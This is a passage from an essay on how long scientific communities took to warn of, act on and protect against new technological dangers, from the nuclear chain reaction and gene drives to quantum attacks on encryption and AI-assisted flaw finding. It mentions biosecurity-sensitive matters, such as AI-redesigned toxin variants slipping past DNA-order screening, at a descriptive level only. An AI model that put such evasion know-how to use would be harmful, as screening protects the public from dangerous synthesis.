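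Lack of demand explains the years after 1988 better than the years before, when the Defense Department was paying researchers to keep secrets separate on a shared computer.

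## Faster and slower responses in other cases

The biologists, strategists and security researchers may each have been unusual, so this section covers the same five events in other cases. Some of the dates are judgement calls, especially those for reorientation.

| Case | First warning | Demonstration | First joint act | Reorientation | Protection in general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1934 | December 1942 | Spring 1939 (it failed) | 1942 | Mid-1940, in American journals |
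| Gene drives | 2003 | Early 2015 | July 2014 | 2015 to 2016 | Late 2010s, in laboratories |
| Mirror life | 2010 | Not yet | December 2024 | Not yet | Voluntary restraint only |
| CRISPR in human embryos | By early 2015 | June 2012 | January 2015 | 2015 | December 2015 (United States); March 2021 (China) |
| Quantum attacks on encryption | 1994 | 2001 | 2006 | 2015 to 2017 | From 2024 |
| AI-designed proteins in DNA orders | 2023 | 2022 to 2023 | Late 2023 | Unclear | Partial, by 2025 |
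| Software flaws found by AI | 2018 | Autumn 2024 | August 2023 | 2026 | Not yet |

### Szilárd and the chain reaction

Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after fleeing Nazi Germany for England. If each neutron released two more, about eighty doublings would produce as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but Szilárd had a mechanism. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and nobody yet knew that a uranium nucleus could split.

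Leo Szilárd asked the British government to keep his 1934 patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a wider scheme that Szilárd proposed in 1935, under which physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with one another. Szilárd had predicted that action would seem "premature" until it was too late. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

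In the six years before the news of fission in January 1939, only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of the news. Szilárd wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot-Curie before they talked about it, but he was in bed with a cold.

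By mid-March, groups in New York and Paris had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the New York group asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing its papers. Szilárd's friends then asked other laboratories to do the same. Two prominent British physicists agreed, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr joined despite doubting that the plan would work.

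Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his team's results, and Weart's account makes the refusal easy to understand. Szilárd had written to him in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. When it did, the request seemed to be the private project of a couple of refugees, because neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support. The French team could not believe that every laboratory would keep a promise not to publish, and if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a news report that wrongly said an American team had announced the same result. On 22 April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

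The second attempt worked. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His plan eased the fear of losing credit because delayed papers would eventually be published with their original dates. France was also falling to the German army that month. Within weeks Breit's committee was deciding what American physicists could publish on fission, with no help from the government.

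Secrecy may have mattered in one instance. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept this quiet. German physicists measured carbon's absorption inaccurately and abandoned it for heavy water, which they never had enough of. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. Szilárd's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

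Every protective step came before the first working chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. But after the discovery of fission in December 1938, the physicists needed about three months to attempt a pact and eighteen to make one hold. Szilárd's five-year head start hardly shortened either delay, though it meant that somebody had a plan ready.

### The search for others like him

AI Impacts went looking for more people who had acted this early. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, which ranged from Swiss mountain fortifications to preparations for a religious apocalypse. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) gives each case a score out of 10 on seven criteria and combines them with these weights:

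| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years between the action and the expected threat | 20 |
| Little feedback while people worked on a solution | 10 |
| Solution needed a complex prediction | 5 |
| Threat was new | 3 |
| Threat was severe | 2 |
| Other scientists were not much concerned | 2 |
| Solution was useful only against this threat | 2 |

No case scored higher than Szilárd's 7.24, and the Asilomar conference scored about 5.7. AI Impacts found no other case that was clearly as prescient as Szilárd's, though six seemed worth a closer look. Most cases fell short because people had plenty of feedback as they went along, or because they acted only a few years ahead.

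The scores are too rough to rank the cases. On average, the high estimate for a case was 80 per cent above the low one, and more than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score. The second-highest score, 7.11, went to Alexander Fleming's warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts says Fleming spoke more than 20 years before anyone documented such bacteria. That is true of the bacteria that cause pneumonia, but researchers had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942. Because the scores depend so heavily on how many years in advance a warning came, Fleming's should probably be a good deal lower.

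Gene drive researchers proposed safeguards before anyone had built a drive that could spread in the wild, though only months before.

### Gene drives

A gene on one of a pair of chromosomes normally has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each offspring. A gene drive raises that chance towards 100 per cent, so it can spread a harmful trait as well as a useful one. In the most discussed kind, the inserted DNA codes for an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. If the copying never failed and carriers bred as well as other animals, the proportion of chromosomes without the drive would be squared each generation, falling from 99 per cent to about 8 per cent in eight generations.

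Austin Burt, a biologist at Imperial College London, proposed such drives in 2003 as a way to fight malaria, and cautioned that the technology was "not to be used lightly". For a decade nobody could build one that would spread in the wild, because the available enzymes were hard to redirect to new targets. CRISPR removed this obstacle because its bacterial enzyme, Cas9, cuts wherever a short piece of guide RNA directs it, and a laboratory can order a new guide cheaply.

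Kevin Esvelt of Harvard, who had helped to develop Cas9 editing, saw what this meant for Burt's design. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, July 2014) described how to build the drives before anyone had done so, and called for public discussion of a "currently theoretical technology". It also proposed safeguards, including a second drive that could overwrite the first. Esvelt and his colleagues went public partly because any laboratory that knew how to use Cas9 could try the idea. Openness was also less dangerous than it would have been for Szilárd, because a drive needs many generations to spread and another drive might partly undo it.

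The demonstration followed within months, early in 2015, when Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier at the University of California, San Diego, made a drive in fruit flies that passed to 97 per cent of offspring. Only one person handled the flies, in a secure insectary, but the enzyme and its guide were encoded together in one piece of DNA. *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control*, a review, records criticism that nothing could have recalled the drive if it had escaped. That July, 27 researchers, including Burt, Esvelt, Gantz and Bier, jointly recommended that experimenters use at least two independent kinds of confinement.

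One safeguard is a split drive, in which the enzyme's gene sits elsewhere in the genome and is inherited in the ordinary way, so the drive soon stops spreading in the wild. Champer, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments*, found that split drives in fruit flies performed much like ordinary ones, which removed one possible reason for scientists to resist them. Bier's university adopted a two-level rule. According to *Assessment of a Split Homing Based Gene Drive for Efficient Knockout*, researchers there followed the suggested guidelines by keeping full drives in a high-security facility and split drives in a simpler one.

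*Harnessing gene drive* (Min, Smidler and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers had made CRISPR gene drives work in four species by 2017. Researchers were also designing "daisy drives", which stay local because they lose a component every few generations.

Agreement about releasing modified organisms into the wild has been harder to reach. In July 2025 regulators in Burkina Faso allowed the research group Target Malaria to release modified mosquitoes, but the group then had to suspend its work there, although the mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), a motion before the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), listed gene drive organisms among those that members should not release for the time being. Delegates rejected a pause by a single vote and adopted case-by-case evaluation with 88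 per cent in favour, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its enzymes might work normally inside the cell, but viruses that infect bacteria could not use it to reproduce, and an animal's immune system might fail to recognise it.

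Nobody has made a mirror cell, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. In 2016 chemists at Tsinghua University in Beijing built a small mirror-image enzyme that could copy mirror-image DNA, but a whole cell would need hundreds of such parts. The magazine *Wired* had discussed the danger of escaped mirror cells as early as 2010, with little effect on research.

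On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article and estimated that the bacteria were at least a decade away. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave it up. The scientists argued that mirror bacteria could feed themselves even though most food has the wrong handedness for them, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and an engineer could give the bacteria photosynthesis.

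This is the earliest joint action in the table relative to the technology, but also the hardest to assess. The scientists asked people to give up something that few had started and nobody was making money from. They did not object to mirror-image drugs, since a single molecule cannot reproduce. If everyone complies, the demonstration will never take place and there will be no lag to measure.

### CRISPR and the edited babies

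The method that revived gene drives could also change human embryos, and biologists responded more slowly to that use. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed in June 2012 that they could direct Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube. Other groups used it in human cells within about seven months. Doudna's first meeting on its use in embryos took place in Napa, California, in January 2015, two and a half years after the test-tube demonstration. Paul Berg and David Baltimore attended, and the organisers had Asilomar in mind. Baltimore had kept human genetic engineering off the Asilomar agenda in 1975, so biologists were taking up a question they had deliberately postponed.

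In March the Napa group published a call to hold off on editing embryos intended for pregnancy. In April a team in Guangzhou reported the first CRISPR experiments on human embryos, using ones that could not develop to birth. An international summit in Washington that December declared it irresponsible to edit embryos intended for pregnancy without evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. The same month Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for such editing.

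The rules did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018, just before a second summit, news broke that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies or about the pregnancy. At least one tried to talk him out of it, but none went public. A similar private warning had worked in 1971, when Berg listened to Pollack and postponed his experiment. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and used worldwide, and an ambitious scientist could ignore the people who disapproved.

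A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and a criminal law against implanting edited embryos took effect in March 2021, a little over two years after his announcement. Other scandals have led to laws about as quickly. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The public learned of it in 1972, and Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974. But the delay is ten years if measured from another scandal on the same list, in which doctors in New York injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. That scandal became known in 1964.

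### Quantum computers and encryption

Cryptographers have had longer to prepare than any other group in the table. Much of the internet's encryption has relied on RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a quantum computer could do this quickly.

The method factors a number by searching for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it divides successive powers of 7 by 15 and keeps the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1 before they repeat. The pattern has length four, and half of that is two, so the method uses the second remainder, 4. The numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length efficiently.

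A team at IBM and Stanford factored 15 this way in 2001, on a machine with seven quantum bits, or qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a real RSA key would take 20 million qubits of realistic quality. Gidney cut the estimate to under a million in 2025, which is still far more than any existing machine has.

Waiting for a large quantum computer before replacing current encryption would be a mistake, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, argued that some secrets will leak if the years that data must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the encryption exceed the years until such a computer arrives. If medical records must stay private for 10 years and their systems take 15 years to replace, work has to begin 25 years before the computer arrives.

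By that standard the response was slow for its first two decades. Researchers held the first conference on quantum-resistant cryptography in 2006, twelve years after Shor's result. The National Security Agency announced in August 2015 that it would plan a move to quantum-resistant methods. In December 2016 the US standards institute, NIST, invited the world's cryptographers to submit designs, and it accepted 69 as complete. The cryptographers tested the designs by attacking one another's work, and NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after its invitation and thirty years after Shor's proof. By then Google had switched on quantum-resistant encryption in its Chrome browser. The US government aims to finish its own move by 2035.

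The long contest was useful because it exposed bad designs before people relied on them. In July 2022, two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived five years of review, in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. An attack also undermined HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a later contest for additional standards. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, each of which doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

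Experts had studied HAWK for two years before the model's work, which took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could act that fast because nobody had deployed it. The owners of a scheme already built into millions of devices would have needed years to withdraw it.

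### DNA orders after AI protein design

Biologists can order DNA from a company instead of cutting it out of an organism. Since 2009 the largest suppliers have agreed to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and to question customers whose orders match. The comparison works only if a dangerous protein has a recognisable sequence. By 2023 AI tools could design a protein with a very different sequence that would probably fold into the same shape, and its DNA might pass the comparison.

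In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to test this. They and colleagues elsewhere designed more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, and many got through the screening software that suppliers use. The team treated the gap as security researchers treat a newly found software flaw. They told the screening companies and the government in confidence, helped write a fix, and published in *Science* only in October 2025. The improved software caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

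In March 2024, more than 90 protein designers also pledged to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Both steps came within about two years of the tools that caused the worry. The biologists could copy the security researchers' practice of private disclosure.

Government action was less steady. In April 2024 the US government issued a framework that would have required federally funded scientists to use suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Suppliers that did not screen could still sell to anyone paying with private money, so even the best software fix helped only with orders that were screened.

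### Software flaws found by AI

Computer security researchers anticipated AI that could find software flaws well before such AI existed. Miles Brundage and colleagues discussed the prospect in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. In August 2023, the Defense Department's research agency announced a contest for AI systems that would find and repair flaws. Google's AI agent Big Sleep gave an early public demonstration in autumn 2024 by finding a memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. The developers fixed the error the same day.

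In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months.

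Fixes for the security flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing programme took much longer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) gives figures from a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. Seven months after the programme began, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, while 4,866 more had been sent to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger had not yet recorded, but even several times as many fixes would leave most of the flaws open.

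Large companies can fix flaws faster. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. In 1988, manufacturers took more than a month to fix two flaws. But many smaller programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

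*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of all flaws recorded. Although that share is steady, the number of flaws attackers exploit has roughly doubled along with the total.

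## How long the lags were and whether several years is typical

In all three main cases, someone warned of the danger before the demonstration or within about three years after it. The communities took longer to turn their research toward the danger, and longer still to put protections into use. The table gives each date, with the time from the demonstration in brackets.

| Event | Recombinant DNA | Hydrogen bomb | Computer networks |
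|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | October 1971 | November 1952 | 1969 |
| First warning | June 1971 (−4 months) | Late 1944 (−8 years) or October 1949 (−3 years) | October 1972 (3 years) |
| First joint act | June 1973 (20 months) | March 1952 (−8 months) | November 1988 (19 years) |
| Reorientation | February 1975 (3 years 4 months) | January 1954 to 1957 (14 months to about 5 years) | 1989 to the late 1990s (20 to nearly 30 years) |
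| Protection in general use | February 1975 (3 years 4 months) or June 1976 (4 years 8 months) | November 1960 (8 years) or June 1962 (9 years 7 months) | Mid-1990s (about 25 years) or August 2004 (35 years) |

The column for networks leaves out the warnings and the task force of 1967, which were about shared computers.

The true lag to a first warning may be even shorter, because some warnings leave no public trace. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted but never sent a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers of some recombinant DNA experiments. Historians looked into Pollack's telephone call because of what it led to, and a similar call that changed nothing would probably be forgotten.

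People don't always use the time an early warning gives them. RAND remarked in 1952 that the United States had done little thinking about thermonuclear weapons between 1946 and 1949, which was more than a third of the time between the wartime warnings and the test. Network engineers had plenty of notice too. Fourteen months after the Air Force panel's report, Metcalfe (1973) complained in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* that ARPANET sites were used to physical barriers and had not protected themselves against remote users. Many people still chose their first names or initials as passwords, and the worm was trying users' names as passwords almost fifteen years later.

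### Choosing where to start and stop

The biologists' response can look almost instant or fairly slow depending on which events mark the start and end of the lag, even if everyone agrees on what happened and when. This table gives the lag in months for four possible starting points and four possible end points.

| Counting from | Vote at the New Hampshire conference, June 1973 | Pause, July 1974 | Second Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | Full guidelines, June 1976 |
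|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joined DNA, October 1971 | 20 | 33 | 40 | 56 |
| Mertz's easier method, June 1972 | 12 | 25 | 32 | 48 |
| Cohen and Boyer's first copied DNA, March 1973 | 3 | 16 | 23 | 39 |
| Boyer's announcement, June 1973 | 0 | 13 | 20 | 36 |

The biologists therefore took either one night or nearly five years to respond. Counting from the summer of 1973 also means that the first warning came two years before the technology, not four months before it.

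The best starting date depends on the question. June 1973 makes sense for judging how quickly biologists reacted to what they knew, because many of them learned of the method then. March 1973 is better for measuring how long people were exposed to a possible danger, since Berg's laboratory never put its joined DNA into a living cell. Starting in October 1971 makes the biologists' lag comparable with those of the other two communities, which are also measured from when the technology first worked.

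On a generous reading, two earlier discussions could also count as joint acts. Berg's audience in Sicily discussed the hazards in the summer of 1971, before the demonstration. At a workshop in Basel in September 1972, according to Fredrickson, about 50 molecular biologists set aside an evening to discuss what the new enzymes could do, including the possible hazards. Neither discussion was a decision, so the vote in New Hampshire is a better choice.

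Factual errors in sources can affect the estimated lag as much as judgement does. Biologists at the 1973 conference asked only for a study, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that they called on their colleagues to suspend experiments. The library's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* correctly dates the request for a pause to July 1974, when it appeared in *Science*. Anyone relying on the first page would make the lag to the pause 13 months too short.

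The lag for the hydrogen bomb depends on which response is taken as the end point. RAND gave its secret briefings eight months before the test, while the main books on limited war came out about five years after it. Several other reasonable end points fall in between. Brodie published his appraisal of thermonuclear weapons 14 months after the test and made a public case for limited war two years after it. By Reinhardt's account, the Air Force began to accept RAND's limited-war studies in 1956, more than three years after the test.

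The starting point is also debatable. The Mike device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need roughly 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. Americans worried about their own cities could reasonably start counting in November 1955, when the Soviet Union exploded a usable megaton weapon. By that count, the first Polaris patrol came five years after the starting point instead of eight, and RAND's briefings came more than three and a half years before it.

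The choice of start date changes the measured lag most for networks. The start can be 1969, when ARPANET began, or January 1983, when it adopted the common rules that created the Internet.

| Event | Years from 1969 | Years from January 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 3 | −10 |
| First joint act | 19 | 6 |
| Reorientation | 20 to nearly 30 | 6 to about 16 |
| Protection in general use | About 25 to 35 | About 12 to 22 |

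One could measure the lag from 1983, because there was little to attack before then. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the Internet had just over 50 networks in late 1983 and more than 500 by the end of 1988. One could also start from 1969, because some early choices lasted. According to GAO, the Defense Department decided early on that each site was responsible for securing its own computers, and this was still true when the worm arrived.

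Measuring lags in calendar years also understates the effect of later delays, because a year's delay left far more people exposed in early 1989 than in 1982. The number of listed host computers grew about 300-fold over that period, so the number of pairs of computers between which an attack could pass grew roughly 90,000-fold.

The security researchers took longer than either of the other communities to act jointly, to reorient and to get protection into use, whether the count starts in 1969 or 1983. The later start makes the gap smaller.

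### What three cases can prove

Three cases would be too few to show that long delays are typical, even if they were drawn at random from all the technologies that ever changed a danger. Suppose researchers took at least two years to reorient in all three. If the true share of such cases were *p*, the chance of this result would be *p*³, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.37. At 95 per cent confidence, the result would therefore rule out only shares below 37 per cent, and delays of two years or more could still occur in a minority of cases.

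Finding long delays in five out of five cases would be enough to conclude that more than half of all cases had them. The researcher would need 29 out of 29 to conclude that more than nine in ten did.

One of the three main cases may not count as a long delay, because the date when the strategists reoriented is disputed. If they had done so by January 1954, when Brodie's article came out, they took only 14 months. That would leave two long delays out of three and cut the lower bound on the share of long delays by more than half, to about 14 per cent.

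### The cases that nobody counts

These cases are not a random sample. Asilomar is famous because scientists stopped their own experiments, so including it is likely to make researchers look quick. Including the 1988 Morris worm makes them look slow, since it is known for catching people unprepared. We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

Searches for good examples have the same trouble. AI Impacts found its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. It was looking for foresight, so it judged Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol a poor example because the problem already existed when he acted. A study of delays would need to include late responses like his. Obscure responses are also hard to find. After 45 minutes, the researcher still had too little information to score the 2006 conference on quantum-resistant cryptography,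 the first joint action in that case.

Communities that never respond are a bigger problem, because they have no lag to measure. Suppose ten communities each face a new danger. Six reorient after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 years, and four never do. A historian who finds only the six will report a median delay of three and a half years, but the median for all ten is six years. Any average taken only from communities that responded will be too short, and without a list of the failures nobody knows by how much.

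Recent cases cause a similar error. An early public demonstration of an AI agent finding software flaws came in autumn 2024, so a lag measured from then could not be much longer than two years by the end of 2026. If defenders take ten years to put their protections into use, the figures won't show a ten-year lag until 2034.

Some very early responses are also missing from the record. A community that persuaded everyone to abandon a dangerous idea before most people had heard of it might leave hardly any trace. The response to mirror life will go missing in this way if it succeeds.

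### Adding the other cases

The other cases give the following lags in years, rounded because many of the dates are approximate. Mirror life is absent because nobody has made a mirror cell.

| Case | First warning | First joint act | Reorientation | Protection in general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | −8 | −4 (it failed) | About 0 | −2½ |
| Gene drives | −12 | −½ | 0 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
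| CRISPR in human embryos | 2½ or less | 2½ | About 3 | 3½ (United States) or 9 (China) |
| Quantum attacks on encryption | −7 | 5 | 14 to 16 | 23 |
| AI-designed proteins in DNA orders | 0 to 1 | About 1 | Unclear | 2 to 3 (partial) |
| Software flaws found by AI | −7 | −1 | 1 to 2 | Not yet |

In six of the nine cases, including the three main ones, the first recorded warning came before the demonstration. In the other three it came within about three years. The median lag to the first joint act is only about a year, and in four cases the group acted before the demonstration.

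Reorientation took longer. The median lag across the eight cases with a usable date is two or three years, depending on the date chosen for the strategists' turn to the hydrogen bomb. The median lag before protection came into general use is between three and seven years across the eight dated cases, depending on whether one counts the first partial safeguard or the fuller one that followed.

Several years therefore fairly describes the middle of the range for reorientation and protection, but it is wrong for first warnings and usually too long for first joint acts. It would also be a poor prediction for any particular community, because the lags varied widely. Physicists turned to the chain reaction at about the time it first worked, cryptographers took around 15 years to turn to quantum attacks, and security researchers took at least 20 to turn to networks.

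The larger sample doesn't make the conclusion much more certain. At most five of the eight dated cases had a delay of more than two years before reorientation. Even if all eight were random and independent, we could conclude only that such delays occur in more than 29 per cent of cases. But they are not independent. CRISPR made both gene drives and embryo editing practical, and Berg and Baltimore took part in the responses to both recombinant DNA and edited embryos. People who have been through one such episode may respond differently to the next.

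### Whether the response came before the harm

A long lag does no damage if the danger takes longer to arrive. Cryptographers published their standards 23 years after the first demonstration, but no quantum computer can yet break a real RSA key. The standards may still have come too late to protect secrets that eavesdroppers have already copied and stored.

Comparing the lag with the time before harm avoids one of the earlier difficulties, the choice of starting point. Moving the starting point changes both by the same amount, so it can't turn a late response into a timely one. The result depends on which response and which harm one compares.

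The harm feared from recombinant DNA never came. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. Any response, or none at all, would therefore have been in time. A harder test is whether the biologists would have responded in time if their fears had been correct.

The precautions would have been in time for tumour viruses, because Berg stopped before the dangerous step, but too late for antibiotic resistance. Cohen and Boyer got bacteria to copy a new combination of resistance plasmids in March 1973, 16 months before the pause. Yi describes another experiment from around the time of the frog-DNA work, in which Cohen and his technician, Annie Chang, moved drug resistance from *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, into *E. coli*. This was close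 to the kind of experiment that Berg's committee later asked everyone to put off. As Grace found, the Asilomar precautions dealt with experiments that were already feasible, so the biologists had left themselves no margin for delay.

People disagreed from the start about how much time was available to respond to the hydrogen bomb. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the advisers who opposed the weapon in 1949 thought American nuclear technology was strong enough for the country to hold back safely, even if the Soviet Union did not. This assumed that the United States could respond in time if it had to. President Truman overruled them, so nobody found out whether they were right.

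No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so the strategists' work came before the worst harm, but this doesn't prove that the United States was protected soon enough. The submarines that gave it a force hard to destroy in a surprise attack began patrols five years after the Soviet Union tested a usable megaton weapon. During those years, the United States depended on bombers that RAND considered too exposed, and on the Soviet Union not attacking them.

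Fallout from the Bravo test harmed Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen in March 1954, only 16 months after the Mike test. The strategists had briefed the Air Force two years earlier, but on other effects of the bomb, so their early start did not help the people harmed by fallout.

The security researchers did worst. Break-ins on ARPANET were already happening when Metcalfe wrote his warning in December 1973, and only the Air Force panel's warning in 1972 came before them. The first large attack, a worm, came in November 1988, and the community held its first joint meeting on open networks six days later. Firewalls did not come into general use until the mid-1990s, more than five years after the worm, and Microsoft released its better-protected version of Windows almost sixteen years after it.

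## Why research communities change direction slowly

Biologists turned to the hazards of recombinant DNA within a few years, while security researchers took decades to turn to networks. Economists have used millions of papers and decades of grant records to measure some of what slows researchers in changing topics. They studied ordinary changes of topic rather than responses to danger, so their results explain the three histories only where the events are consistent with them.

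### What a move costs the researcher

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to researchers' work when they leave their usual subject. The working paper covered 37 million scientific papers and 1.8 million US patents, and the version *Nature* published in 2025 covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents.

A researcher's "pivot" measures how far a new paper moves from their earlier work, based on the journals it cites and those the researcher cited in the previous three years. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of citation counts, treated as vectors. The pivot is 0 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before and 1 if every journal is new to them. Suppose a biochemist has cited one journal 30 times and another 40 times, and her new paper cites the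 second journal four times and an unfamiliar one three times. The cosine is 160 ÷ (50 × 5), or 0.64, so her pivot is 0.36.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. For patents the rates were 8.0 and 3.8 per cent. This penalty for large pivots appeared in 93 per cent of the 154 scientific fields and has grown over five decades. Large pivots did even worse at producing the rare successes in the top 0.1 per cent.

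Well-known researchers lose the benefit of their reputation when they move to a new audience, but this explains only part of the penalty for changing subjects. Among papers that the same person published in the same journal in the same year, the penalty was still about 72 per cent as steep. Lack of grounding in the new subject may matter more. Papers with large pivots combined sources in unusual ways but rarely used the combinations that experts in the field relied on. RAND's analysts had a similar weakness in 1952, when they omitted fallout from their list of the hydrogen bomb's effects.

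Papers that moved far from their authors' earlier work still faced a penalty during the COVID-19 pandemic, despite the urgency. Nobody had studied the disease before 2020, but by May of that year 4.5 per cent of all new scientific papers dealt with it. The median pivot, a measure of how far a paper departs from its authors' earlier work, was 0.82 for these papers and 0.60 for others. Citations had not yet built up, so Hill and colleagues judged papers by how often each journal had published highly cited papers in the past. COVID papers appeared in better journals on average, but the advantage shrank as the pivot grew. The 45 per cent of COVID papers with the largest pivots did worse than papers on other subjects whose authors had stayed fairly close to their earlier work. The same pattern held among papers by the same scientist, so a tendency for weaker scientists to move further does not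 fully explain it.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the reviewer praised the data but suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also objected to measuring pivots by journal instead of by field. A biologist who starts citing a new journal on her old subject would seem to have changed subjects. The patent results partly address this objection, because Hill and colleagues measured those pivots with technology codes.

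The reviewer's other complaint, that the study neglects the benefits of changing direction, is harder to answer. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and had trouble getting funds as relations between the two countries worsened. Those who changed topics lost less funding, though their work had less citation impact. Citations are also a poor measure of the public value of spotting a danger early, since RAND's secret report would have received close to none.

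The three main cases fit the penalty fairly well. Most of the biologists attended meetings about hazards and then went back to their own experiments, and RAND's analysts applied familiar bombing calculations to a larger bomb. A security researcher who moved from mathematical proofs to network attacks had to learn a different kind of work and might not get academic credit for it. Spafford's advisers, for example, saw no future in that work.

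### The influence of established leaders

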